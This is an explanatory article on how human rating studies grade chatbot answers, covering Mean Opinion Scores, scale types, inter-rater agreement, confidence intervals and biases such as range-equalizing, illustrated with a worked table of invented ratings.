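# Mean Opinion Scores and Inter-Rater Agreement in Grading Chatbot Answers

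## What a human rating study of chatbot answers consists of

A human rating study measures how good a chatbot's answers are by having people read and score them. Each rater usually gives each answer a whole number on a short fixed scale, most often from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the researchers average the scores. The average is called the Mean Opinion Score (MOS), a term from telephone engineering, where listeners rated the sound of calls. Many studies also report an agreement coefficient, such as Cohen's kappa, which measures how closely the raters agreed.

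People rate chatbot answers because a computer cannot easily mark an answer that has no single correct wording. The simplest automatic method, exact match, gives credit only when a reply is identical to a reference answer that the researchers have accepted as correct. *CLEV* (2025) reports that in free-form question answering this often penalizes replies that give the right meaning in slightly different words. For example, "4 July 1776" would fail against "July 4th, 1776", even though the question has only one right answer. A patient who asks how to look after the gum once a tooth is out could get twenty good replies with hardly a sentence in common. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) says that automated metrics work poorly for text of that length and that human judgment is still considered the gold standard, above all in fields such as health care and law. It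 reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 computational linguistics conferences, all of which used human raters, and found that half also used language models as judges. In such studies, researchers often also use the human ratings to check how good the automated judge is.

### Items, raters and criteria

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) provides a form for describing any human rating study of chatbot answers. It has fields for the sample of answers, the raters, the criteria, the rating instrument, how raw scores are converted into reported ones, and the agreement between raters. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses* (Ispir, Aslan and Akay, October 2026), a dental study, is a good example because it describes nearly all of these in detail. The researchers put 33 patient questions to four chatbots (ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini,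 DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3) and had three dentists score the 132 replies.

Each of those replies is an item, meaning one thing to be rated, in this case one chatbot's answer to one question. The choice of items determines what the average score describes. The dental team asked the chatbots which questions people most often ask them, dropped any question that only one chatbot had named, and tidied the wording of the rest. They avoided questions from real patients, which can contain personal details, misspellings, incomplete medical histories and expressions of worry. The team acknowledges that their scores therefore describe how the chatbots handle clean, standard questions. They also kept only the first complete reply to each question, although the same chatbot might have given a better or worse answer on a second try.

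There seems to be no settled practice for how many items a study should include. Among the papers that Mei and colleagues read, the number ranged from 10 to 23,040, with a median of 170, and 15% of the papers did not report it. None of the papers used a power analysis (a calculation of how large a sample must be to detect a difference of a given size) to choose the number.

Raters score the items, and an expert rater is one qualified in the subject of the answers. All three dentists were, though their experience ranged from about five years to more than twenty, and two of them had also helped choose the questions. Three is the most common number of raters in the papers that Mei and colleagues surveyed, followed by two. Of the papers that describe their raters, half recruited people they call domain experts, 31% recruited students, and 13% used their own authors. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025)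 collected 25 ratings from online crowd workers for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Several answers to such a request may be equally valid, and three raters would have been too few to show the full spread of opinion about each one, which the researchers wanted to see.

Not every rater has to score every answer. In the dental study they all did, so the ratings fill a complete grid of 132 rows and three columns. Physicians' time is expensive, however, and *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes a common compromise. All ten raters scored the answers to a core set of 200 questions. For the remaining questions, two physicians scored each set of answers, and another stepped in where those two could not be reconciled. The core set allows a comparison of all ten raters on the same material, and dividing up the rest lets the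 study cover more questions. The resulting grid has missing ratings, which only some agreement coefficients can handle.

Raters also need to know what they are judging. The dentists scored each reply separately for clinical accuracy and for global quality, which covered organization, flow and usefulness to a patient. They also filled in a checklist on how understandable and actionable the reply was. The team chose not to combine these measures into one overall score, because good writing could then offset clinical errors.

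Shimorina and Belz sort criteria by whether anyone can say, in general, what a perfect output would be. They class grammar as a correctness criterion because a text is perfectly grammatical when it contains no grammatical errors. Fluency is a goodness criterion, since a text with no disfluencies might still be more fluent, and a judge can only say which of two texts is better. They also separate criteria that a rater can apply to the text alone from those that require something outside it. Factual accuracy, for example, requires a source of knowledge to check against. A rater who lacks that knowledge and has no reference answer will probably have to judge by how the answer reads.

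A criterion with "accuracy" in its name often covers more than whether statements are true. The dental team's clinical accuracy criterion includes completeness, appropriateness and safety, so a reply in which every sentence is true can still lose points for leaving out a warning. Two dentists can therefore agree on every fact in a reply and still score it differently because they disagree about what it should have mentioned.

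The same raters can agree well on one criterion and less well on another. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy. Three raters scored 43 items from 0 to 2 for correctness and for groundedness, which is roughly whether a reply keeps to the documents the system has looked up. Groundedness applied to only 39 of the items, because a filter had blocked the other four before the system looked anything up. The three raters gave identical groundedness scores to about nine items in ten. They agreed less closely on correctness, where they often split between a 1 and a 2.

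### The scale

A five-point scale is one of several rating methods in use. In the survey by Mei and colleagues, 26% of papers asked for a yes-or-no judgment and 22% asked raters which of two answers was better, a method called pairwise comparison. Another 22% used a Likert scale, a row of worded grades such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and 21% used a numeric scale. Some papers used more than one method.

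The type of scale determines how the resulting numbers may be used. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) is still the standard account of scale types, and it distinguishes them by how much the numbers could change without losing any information.

A nominal scale uses numbers only as labels, like the numbers on football shirts. The numbers can be changed freely as long as each class has a different one. For example, raters might tick a reason for rejecting an answer, such as "off-topic" or "factual error", which researchers then code as 1 or 2. Researchers can count the answers in each class, but an average of the codes would be meaningless.

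An ordinal scale adds order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where each mineral is harder than the one before it, by no particular amount. Any renumbering that keeps the order keeps all the information. An interval scale adds equal steps, as on a thermometer: the difference between 10 and 15 degrees Celsius is the same as that between 20 and 25, and the only renumberings that preserve this are those that multiply by a positive constant and add another, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. (A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero as well. No rating of chatbot answers comes close to that.)

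Ratings from 1 to 5 have an order, but it is doubtful that the steps between them are equal. In the dental team's wording for clinical accuracy, a reply drops from 5 to 4 for something like an imprecise statement or a minor omission. It drops from 3 to 2 when it is clinically unreliable rather than partly accurate with relevant gaps. Both drops lower the score by one point, but a patient would probably not consider them equal.

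The spacing between grades affects the average. If the top grade were worth 7 instead of 5, the order of the grades and the grade at the median (the middle rating when all are sorted) would stay the same, but the average would change, possibly enough to alter which of two chatbots scores higher. By strict rules, then, researchers should not average ordinal ratings. Stevens agreed, but in the same paragraph he declined to forbid the practice because it often "leads to fruitful results". He warned that such an average is in error to the extent that the steps are unequal, but this warning is hard to act on when nobody has measured the steps. Most people who evaluate chatbots average the ratings anyway, and a Mean Opinion Score treats the five grades as equally spaced whether or not anyone states that assumption.

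### Ten answers and three raters

The table below contains invented ratings that are used in all the later calculations and are few enough to check by hand. Three people each rated the same ten chatbot answers to technical questions for overall quality, from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Rater A is a specialist in the subject, rater C is a layperson, and rater B's background is unspecified.

| Answer | Rater A (specialist) | Rater B | Rater C (layperson) |
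|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Most of the disagreements are by a single point, which can happen when one person's "good" is another's "excellent". The raters differ by more on Answer 9, which is fluent and well organized but contains a technical error. The specialist gives it the lowest mark on the scale and the layperson gives it a 4.

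A study would summarize these thirty numbers with a mean and an agreement coefficient. The mean estimates how good the answers seemed to the people who read them, and the coefficient estimates how much that impression depended on who was asked. A high value of one does not imply a high value of the other. *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients* (Gerhardinger, Straub and colleagues, 2026) describes a study from a German hospital in which eight clinicians judged three chatbots' replies to 15 common questions about emergency care. For each question, the clinicians rated how far they agreed that the replies, taken together, were complete, empathetic, clear and of a suitable length. Approval ranged from 65% for completeness to 79% for clarity. The paper reports agreement as the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from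 real differences between items. The ICC has a maximum of 1, and in this study it was between −0.18 and 0.05.

The clinicians mostly approved of the chatbots' answers but barely agreed on which questions the chatbots had handled better or worse. Clarity had the highest approval of any criterion and also the lowest agreement figure. Gerhardinger and colleagues reasonably advise caution with figures from so few raters, but high approval is compatible with low agreement. An approval rate of 79% can occur when eight people each object to a different handful of answers.

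The dental study had a milder form of this problem. Gemini had the highest average for both clinical accuracy and global quality, and the differences among the four chatbots were statistically significant. Yet the ICC for the dentists' averaged scores was 0.486 for accuracy and 0.349 for quality. The quality value means that only about a third of the variation in the averaged quality scores came from differences between the replies. Ispir and colleagues class both ICCs as poor and therefore tell readers to weigh the ranking together with the agreement figures. Only about half of the papers in the conference survey with more than one rater reported any agreement figure, so readers of the others can't do this.

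### Reliability and validity

Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability, which is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same items match. Validity is how well a rating measures what it is meant to measure, such as whether an answer is correct. Suppose a chatbot answers a technical question incorrectly, and three raters miss the error and each give the answer 5 out of 5. The answer then has perfect agreement and the highest possible average despite being wrong.

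Answer 7 in the table has three fives, and the row would look the same whether the answer was excellent or raters A, B and C all shared a misconception. Artstein and Poesio note in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of agreement statistics, that two observers of the same event may share a prejudice and both be objectively wrong.

They treat reliability as a precondition of validity, arguing that if raters are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the rating scheme does not suit the material. This seems right for correctness, since an answer cannot both contain an error and be free of it. It is less convincing for matters of taste. Two people who disagree about whether a poem is good may both have understood the instructions and reported their opinions accurately, and a study of opinions ought to record that disagreement. Mei and colleagues note that a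 low agreement figure could come from honest differences of opinion or from instructions nobody could follow, and that the figure does not distinguish between the two.

The raters disagree about Answer 9, most likely because A knows the subject well enough to see the error. Their disagreement will lower any agreement figure. If a second layperson replaced A and also gave the answer a 4, agreement on it would rise, but its average score would move further from what the answer deserves.

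## How a Mean Opinion Score is computed and how precise it is

### From telephone lines to chatbots

The Mean Opinion Score began as a way to grade telephone connections. Listeners sat in a quiet room, heard speech over different connections and rated the sound of each. The standard description of these tests is *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Engineers usually call it P.800. The most relevant method here is Absolute Category Rating, in which the listener hears one recording at a time, with nothing to compare it with, and chooses one of five labels: excellent, good, fair, poor or bad. Researchers convert the labels to numbers from 5 down to 1 and average them to get the Mean Opinion Score.

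The same connection can have more than one MOS. The previous edition, ITU's *Methods for Subjective Determination of Transmission Quality* (1993), describes both listening tests and conversation tests, in which people talk over the connection and then rate it. A connection with a long delay may sound perfect in a recording and still be unpleasant to talk on. ITU published *Mean Opinion Score (MOS) Terminology* (2003) to prevent confusion between such scores. The current version, ITU's *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology* (2016), also known as P.800.1, has separate terms for listening, talking and conversational quality, and for scores given by people and scores predicted by a model. A companion standard, P.800.2 (ITU, 2016), lists the minimum information to publish with a MOS, since scores from separate experiments are seldom comparable.

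Researchers often leave out details of how they collected their ratings, even in the study of speech. *Stuck in the MOS pit* (Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) surveyed papers from 2021 and 2022 on computer-generated speech. Most did not report the labels on the scale, the size of its steps or the instructions to listeners. Many did not make clear whether listeners had rated how natural the speech sounded or how good it was overall.

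ITU has a separate standard for chatbots, *Subjective quality evaluation of text-based chatbots* (2022), or P.852. ITU approved it in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT, and its examples are customer service and sales chatbots. Participants come to a laboratory and use the chatbot to carry out a realistic task set by the researchers. They judge the chatbot only by what a user can see. The standard also covers Wizard-of-Oz simulation, in which a hidden person plays the part of the chatbot so that researchers can test a design before building it.

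ITU sorts the questions for participants into three groups, which cover the participant's background, the individual interaction, and the overall impression of the system. The questions address aspects of quality such as the information the chatbot provided, how it communicated and behaved, and whether the participant would find it acceptable. Much of this structure comes from P.851, which ITU (2003) wrote for telephone systems that hold a spoken dialogue.

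P.852 is the chatbot equivalent of a conversation test. It measures a user's experience of an interaction, so a user who finishes the task quickly and pleasantly may rate the chatbot highly without learning that one of its statements was false. Many studies of language models use "MOS" more loosely, for any average of 1-to-5 ratings, including ratings of single answers by people who never used the chatbot. Rating single answers this way is closer to a listening test, with text in place of the recording. The ten answers and three raters in the table are an example.

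Whether raters watch an answer appear or read it once it is finished can affect the score. In *QoNext*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) had more than 70 people rate GPT-4o answers that appeared on screen at controlled speeds, with pauses of three, five or seven seconds. Accuracy had the largest effect on people's overall impression, but the average score also fell sharply at the slowest speed, a tenth of a second per token (a token is a word or part of one). Raters who read finished answers in a spreadsheet would not see this delay.

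### Computing the average

For N ratings r₁ to r_N, the formula is

$$\text{MOS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

The thirty ratings in the table add up to 113, so the MOS is 113/30 = 3.77. Each rater's average is close to this, at 3.7 for A and 3.8 for both B and C.

Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definition of QoE Metrics*, give a second form of the formula, which multiplies each grade by the share of ratings it received and adds up the results. (QoE is quality of experience, the engineers' term for how good a service seems to the person using it.) The table has one rating of 1, four 2s, four 3s, thirteen 4s and eight 5s, so the result is again 3.77. This form shows that the average depends only on how many ratings each grade received, not on who gave them or to which answers.

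Some published scores involve more steps. *QoNext* collected 15,768 ratings and first rescaled each person's ratings to remove differences in how harshly people grade and how much of the scale they use. It then discarded 594 ratings as outliers and averaged the remaining 15,174 into 1,020 MOS values, about 15 ratings for each. Its filter excluded anyone whose ratings had a correlation below 0.5 with the group's average. This is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, but with technical answers it could also exclude a rater who disagreed because they knew more than the others.

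### The dispute over averaging grades

Stevens's doubt about averaging ordinal ratings applies to Absolute Category Rating because raters choose words, which are converted to numbers afterwards. For this reason, Seufert (2019) argues in *Fundamental Advantages of Considering Quality of Experience Distributions over Mean Opinion Scores* that researchers should stop relying on the average. On an ordinal scale, a difference between two averages has no clear meaning, and a percentage change has even less. A 100% improvement moves a service up one grade if it starts at "bad" (1), but two grades if it starts at "poor" (2). It would also be odd to call a "good" (4) answer four times as good as a "bad" one.

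Other researchers think the worry is overblown. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016) reports averages of crowd workers' ratings and cites two sources in defense of doing so. Carifio and Perla called such methods "perfectly appropriate" for Likert scales, and Norman wrote that researchers could use them "with no fear of coming to the wrong conclusion". The paper notes that the debate had by then lasted more than 50 years. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a count in which 68 of 85 papers also treated ordinal ratings as if the steps were equal. It also cites work by Howcroft and Rieser showing that this makes statistical tests less likely to detect a real difference. Norman's assurance therefore seems too strong, because missing a real difference is also a wrong conclusion.

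The usual alternative is the median, which requires only that the grades can be put in order. The median of the thirty ratings is 4, and so is the mode, the most frequent grade. But the median is coarse, because on a five-point scale it nearly always falls on a whole grade. Two decent chatbots would often both have a median of 4 even if one was clearly better.

Seufert proposes reporting how many ratings fell in each grade. Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues (2016) had made a similar case in *QoE beyond the MOS*, without relying on the objection to averaging ordinal ratings. They point out that even if the steps between grades were equal, a MOS of 3 could mean that everyone gave a 3, or that half the users gave a 5 and half gave a 1. A company that wants 95% of its customers to be satisfied needs to know which of these happened.

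In the table, Answers 6 and 9 both average 2.33, but the raters gave Answer 6 scores of 2, 3 and 2, and Answer 9 scores of 1, 2 and 4. They agree that Answer 6 is weak but disagree about Answer 9, whose average is close only to B's rating. Whole studies can also have the same average but different ratings. Each row below has thirty ratings that add up to 113. The first row contains the ratings from the table, and the other two are invented for comparison.

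| Ratings | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Median | Good or better | Poor or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten answers | 1 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 8 | 3.77 | 4 | 70% | 17% |
| Mild approval | 0 | 0 | 7 | 23 | 0 | 3.77 | 4 | 77% | 0% |
| Sharp split | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 3.77 | 5 | 70% | 30% |

The median is the same for the ten answers and the case of mild approval, and it is highest for the sharply split ratings. The share of ratings that are good or better is the same for the ten answers and the sharp split. The share that are poor or worse differs across all three rows, and it probably matters most for technical or medical answers.

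Telephone planners used to estimate these shares from the MOS itself, with conversion formulas based mostly on tests from the 1970s and 1980s. According to Hoßfeld and colleagues, a MOS of 3.5 converts to just under 8% poor or worse. The ten answers have a higher MOS but more than twice that share of low ratings, so the old conversions would be a bad guide to chatbots.

The full counts can also show whether unequal steps between grades could change which of two chatbots comes out ahead. Seufert borrows stochastic dominance from decision theory. One set of ratings dominates another if, for every grade, its share of ratings at or below that grade is no larger than the other's. The dominant set then has an average at least as high as the other's, however the grades are spaced.

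Seufert applies this to ratings from an online study, in which one test condition averaged 2.39 and another 2.79. Neither dominated, because the condition with the higher average also had a slightly larger share of "bad" ratings, 19% against 18%. Unequal steps could therefore reverse the order, but going by the counts, the step from "bad" to "poor" would have to be about thirty times as large as each of the other steps, which is hard to believe. Averaging did no harm in that case, and it probably does little harm in most comparisons where one set of ratings is clearly better. A study can print the five counts in one line so that readers can check this themselves.

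### Two confidence intervals for the same ratings

A different set of questions and raters would have produced a somewhat different MOS. A 95% confidence interval indicates how large this variation is. It is a range computed by a method that would include the true average in about 95% of repeated studies.

The textbook calculation starts from the standard deviation of the ratings, which measures their spread and is 1.10 for the thirty ratings in the table. Dividing it by the square root of the number of ratings gives the standard error, 1.10/√30 = 0.20, which measures the uncertainty of the average. Multiplying the standard error by a factor from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the small sample and is 2.05 for thirty ratings, gives ±0.41, or an interval from 3.35 to 4.18.

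This interval is too narrow because the calculation treats the thirty grades as independent pieces of information about the chatbot, when they cover only ten answers. Answer 7 received three 5s largely because it is a good answer, so once A has given it a 5, the 5s from B and C add little information. If a thousand people graded the same ten answers with the same spread of grades, the formula would give an interval of about ±0.02, even though the extra grades would not show how the chatbot handles other questions.

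A better method is to average the three ratings of each answer first and treat the ten averages as the data. The averages range from 2.33 to 5.00 and have a standard deviation of 0.96. The standard error is 0.96/√10 = 0.30 and the t factor for ten values is 2.26, so the interval is ±0.68, from 3.08 to 4.45. On the scale's labels, the interval runs from just above "fair" to midway between "good" and "excellent".

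*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) offers a formula for the same problem in automatic tests of language models, where several questions may concern one passage of text. It keeps the individual scores and corrects the standard error:

$$SE_{\text{corrected}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{k}\,\sum_{i<j} d_{ki}\,d_{kj}$$

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of scores, and d_{ki} is score i in cluster k minus the overall mean. In the table, a cluster is the three ratings of one answer. The formula multiplies the d values of each pair of ratings within a cluster, so two ratings on the same side of the mean increase the standard error and two on opposite sides reduce it. The table's standard error rises from 0.20 to 0.29, almost the same as the 0.30 from the ten averages.

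Neither method is reliable with so few answers. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that intervals based on the normal distribution fail in language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, and it makes the same criticism of the clustered version. The ±0.68 is best read as a rough figure.

The problem is more obvious for a single answer. Answer 1 has ratings of 5, 5 and 4, and the textbook interval around its average runs from 3.2 to 6.1 on a scale that stops at 5. Answer 7 has three 5s, so its standard deviation is zero and its interval has no width, even though three ratings can't remove all uncertainty. Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Interval Estimators for MOS Values*, say that cutting off the part beyond the scale is not a correct solution. They recommend a more cautious method that counts the steps from the lowest grade to each rating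 as successes out of a possible four. Answer 7 then has 12 successes out of 12, and its interval runs from about 3.9 to 5.

### The raters are also a sample

In a telephone test, each listener typically rates a given connection once, so the listeners are the sample, and guidance on sample size is about how many people to include. Hoßfeld and colleagues cite an ITU recommendation of at least 24 participants in a controlled setting, or 35 in a public one, for tests of audiovisual quality. Chatbot studies tend to have many answers but very few raters, most often three.

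The ±0.68 interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of the three raters. If a stricter person replaced B and gave every answer one point less than B did, each answer's average would fall by a third of a point, and the MOS would drop from 3.77 to 3.43. The interval would still be ±0.68, because lowering all ten averages by the same amount doesn't change their spread.

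Raters differ much more on some tasks than on others. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative proposals by teams, attributes a variance of 1.089 in its ratings to differences between raters, compared with 0.208 to differences between teams and 0.084 to differences between proposals from the same team. With three raters drawn from that population, the choice of raters alone would give the average a standard error of about 0.6 (the square root of 1.089/3), however many proposals they read. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025) had three raters score model-written code against a predefined rubric and found a rater variance of only 0.0014. Scoring code against a detailed rubric probably leaves much less room for personal standards than judging creativity does.

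The three raters' averages in the table are almost identical, so the data contain no sign that some people grade more strictly than others, but three raters are far too few to rule it out.

A comparison between two chatbots is more reliable than a single score if the same people rate both, because a strict rater lowers both averages by the same amount and leaves the difference unchanged. In *Too Late to Prune*, the difference in the main comparison between groups of teams was 0.39 points, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.67, despite large variation between raters.

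Using the same raters for every system does not remove every problem, because raters can also differ in which system they prefer. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured how much this matters for summaries of news articles. Sixty people rated summaries from four systems and human-written reference summaries, and the researchers used the ratings to estimate how much people varied in strictness and in taste. They then simulated studies in which all the systems were equally good, each with 100 articles and three ratings per summary, a common design. An ordinary t-test should have produced a false positive in 5% of these studies, but it did so in about 40% when the same three people did all the rating.

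A rater who likes one system's style will favor it a hundred times, and the t-test treats those ratings as a hundred separate pieces of evidence. Steen and Markert recommend a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that estimates each rater's habits along with the differences between systems. Their version also works with ordered grades and does not assume that the steps between grades are equal. Researchers can also divide the raters into separate groups and treat each group's average rating as one data point, but they must plan for this in advance and have enough raters to form several groups.

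Readers often cannot tell whether a published study has this problem. Steen and Markert surveyed 95 studies, published from 2017 to 2019, in which people rated summaries. Only 26 fully described who rated which summaries. A study that reports only "100 summaries with three ratings each" could have used three raters or three hundred. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found similar gaps in papers from a large 2019 conference on language processing. Of the rating experiments it examined, 34% did not report the number of ratings per item and 28% did not report the total number of raters.

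### More answers or more ratings of each

Researchers with a limited budget must choose between rating more answers and rating each answer more times. Rating more answers usually gives a more precise MOS. If the answers and ratings vary as they do in the table, thirty different answers with one rating each would give an interval of about ±0.42. The ten answers with three ratings each give ±0.68, and even an unlimited number of ratings for those ten would narrow it only to about ±0.61. The textbook figure of ±0.41 is therefore roughly the precision the study would have had with thirty answers rated once each.

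Under the same assumptions, 100 answers with three ratings each would give about ±0.19. An older survey cited in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* found a median of 100 texts per study, and it warns that most studies of this size cannot detect small differences between models. Mei and colleagues found a median of 170 items for 2024 and 2025, which would give about ±0.14. The interval for a difference between two chatbots is wider if each answers its own set of questions. With 100 answers each, it would be about ±0.27, so a lead of 0.2 points could easily be chance. None of these figures include the uncertainty that comes from the choice of raters.

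Steen and Markert reach the same conclusion about how to allocate a fixed number of ratings. Studies that gave each rater a separate set of articles were better at detecting differences between systems than studies in which several people rated the same summaries. They also found that a study with only a few raters has little statistical power once the analysis accounts for the raters' habits. However, a study with one rating per answer cannot report any agreement figure. A shared core set, as in the German clinical study, is a reasonable compromise.

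The advice changes when researchers want to know how opinion about each answer is distributed. Pandita, Welty and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), using three datasets that have many ratings per item and record who gave each one. DICES contains 350 chatbot conversations that all 123 raters labeled for safety. A Stanford dataset contains 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 raters labeled for toxicity in batches of 20. D3code contains 4,554 items that 4,309 people from 21 countries labeled for offensiveness. None of the datasets contains 1-to-5 ratings of answer quality, so the exact budgets may not carry over to a MOS.

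The researchers created artificial studies by resampling, which means drawing items and ratings at random from the real data, with repeats allowed. They did this in three ways:

- **Raters tracked:** draw a set of items and a set of raters, and use the same raters for every item. This requires a complete grid like that of DICES.
- **Raters not tracked:** draw a set of items, then draw raters separately for each one. A harsh rater's habits no longer carry over from item to item.
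- **Batches tracked:** draw whole batches, then items and raters within each batch. This matches the way crowd workers often receive their tasks.

Each artificial study compared two imaginary models. One gave responses drawn from the human ratings, and the other did the same except that a fraction of its responses were altered at random, so a good test should find it worse. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each of nine budgets, from 100 to 50,000 total ratings, with 1 to 100 ratings per item. The table shows the smallest budget that gave a statistically significant result when 30% of the responses were altered, with the number of ratings per item in brackets. One measure compares only the most common label for each item, and the other compares the full distribution of labels.

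| Data and resampling | Most common label | Full distribution of labels |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, raters not tracked | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (40) |
| DICES, raters tracked | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| D3code, raters not tracked | 10,000 (100) | 1,000 (100) |
| Stanford, raters not tracked | 500 (1) | 500 (9) |
| Stanford, batches tracked | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (20) |

For DICES and D3code, comparing full distributions required a fifth or a tenth as many ratings as comparing the most common labels. Comparing distributions worked best with dozens of ratings per item, far more than the three to five that Pandita and colleagues describe as standard. For the Stanford comments, one rating per item was enough to compare the most common labels, which fits the advice to spread ratings over more items. Using dozens of ratings per item is compatible with Steen and Markert's recommendation, because estimating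 an average score requires many answers, while measuring how opinions on a single answer vary requires many ratings of that answer.

Accounting for which rater gave each rating weakened the evidence in both datasets where the team could test this. With the Stanford comments, the necessary budget doubled for one measure and rose fivefold for the other, though the true increases may be somewhat different because the team tried only nine budgets. With DICES, the budgets in the table stayed the same, but the p-value for the most common label (the probability of so large a difference arising by chance) rose from 0.019 to 0.045. The effect was larger when the models were harder to tell apart. With 20% of responses altered, 25,000 ratings were enough for that measure when the team ignored who gave them, but 50,000 were too few when it took the raters into account.

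This kind of analysis needs each rater to have the same identifier across items. Pandita and colleagues note that public datasets often omit these identifiers, and without them nobody can later correct an interval that is too narrow.

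## What moves a mean score besides the quality of the answer

If one study reports a MOS of 4.1 for a chatbot and another reports 3.8 for a rival, the figures do not show which chatbot is better. ITU's *Mean opinion score interpretation and reporting* (2016), the standard known as P.800.2, advises against directly comparing scores from separate experiments unless the experiments were designed for that purpose, and even then it calls for a statistical analysis to check that the comparison is valid. Narrow confidence intervals don't remove the problem, because they account only for sampling error, and a study's set-up can raise or lower nearly all of its ratings together.

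### The other items in the test

People who rate a series of things tend to use the whole scale, however good or bad the series is, which researchers call range-equalizing bias. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) measured its effect on ratings of computer-generated voices in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*. They started from an existing test in which 304 listeners had rated 187 voices, some of them recordings of real people. They then ran four new tests with different listeners, using roughly the best half, quarter, eighth and sixteenth of those voices. The smallest set had 11 voices, five of them human.

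Nobody in the original test gave a 1 to any sample from those 11 voices, but listeners in the new test, who heard nothing worse, gave many 1s. The lowest-ranked voice scored 1.28 points lower than in the original test. The largest drop in each of the other new tests was also about a point, while the scores of a few of the best voices rose by at most 0.15.

Some of the 1.28 may have another cause. Only 24 people took the smallest test, and Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that this voice's original rank was unreliable. But a drop of about a point in all four tests is hard to attribute to chance. The listeners kept some sense of absolute quality, since they still gave the 11 best voices more high grades than low ones.

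A narrow range also has an advantage. The original test found statistically significant differences in only two of the 55 pairs among the top 11 voices, while the new test found them in 25. Researchers who want to distinguish between several good chatbots should therefore leave out the bad ones and accept that the weakest of the good ones may get a low score.

The bias can also make a system appear to get worse over time. Cooper and Yamagishi describe a repeat of a 2013 speech competition in which listeners heard three of the old systems alongside four modern ones. The old systems kept their order but lost a full point each. Tacotron 2, a speech system, had a MOS of 4.53 in its original paper in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 one. Those three tests differed in many other ways, so they do not prove anything, but we would expect this decline if listeners were comparing Tacotron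 2 with better and better systems. ADAPT Centre's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric* describes four more experiments on synthetic speech in which a MOS also behaved like a relative score.

All of this evidence comes from ratings of sound, but the same effects very likely apply to readers of chatbot answers. Chatbots have improved so quickly that a 4.1 given three years ago probably reflects comparison with much weaker chatbots than a 4.1 given today.

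The choice of items also affects the average directly. Answers 6 and 9 are the weakest in the table of ten, and without them the MOS would rise from 3.8 to 4.1 even if no grades changed. If the raters had never seen those two answers, they might also have been harsher on Answer 4, the next weakest.

One partial remedy is to include anchors, which are samples of known quality that every rater sees. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment that kept the anchors constant, and the scores still changed depending on whether the other samples were mostly good or mostly poor.

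### The labels and length of the scale

The same word can stand for different numbers on different scales. On ITU's listening scale, "bad" is the lowest grade, 1. Cooper and Yamagishi's listeners could also choose "very bad", so "bad" counted as 2. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) told people rating chatbot answers that 3.1 to 4.0 meant "good" and 4.1 to 5.0 meant "excellent", so a score of 4.1 is "excellent" on their scale but barely better than "good" on ITU's.

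In experiments where people mark the position of each of the usual five labels on a line from the worst imaginable to the best imaginable, they space the labels unevenly. For example, the step from "fair" to "good" may be larger than the step from "good" to "excellent". The spacing may also change when researchers translate the labels, although some experiments found no significant effect of translation on the scores.

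The end points of the scale also affect the mean. A 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5 is 78% of the way from the bottom to the top, and so is a 3.9 on a scale from 0 to 5. A reader who overlooks the difference in scales would see a lead of 0.2 where there is none. Converting one scale to the other makes the scores comparable only if people use both scales in the same way.

Li and colleagues tested how consistently people grade on different scales. Twelve graduate students each scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, in separate sessions about a week or more apart. The items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, included chatbot answers, summaries, moral dilemmas and pairs of sentences to rate for similarity of meaning.

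The ICC for the average of the twelve people was 0.957 on the 0–5 scale, 0.941 on 0–10 and 0.953 on 0–100. These figures are high partly because averaging twelve ratings cancels out much of the disagreement. The ICC for a single person would be roughly 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63.

The dip on the 0–10 scale is weak evidence against that scale. It came almost entirely from the six men, whose ICC as a group fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836. The six women's ICC barely changed, and in such small groups one or two unusual people could cause the drop. The most reliable of the three scales also depended on the material. For summaries it was 0–100, at 0.963 compared with 0.930 for 0–5. For chatbot answers to open-ended questions it was 0–5, at 0.899 compared with 0.862 for 0–100.

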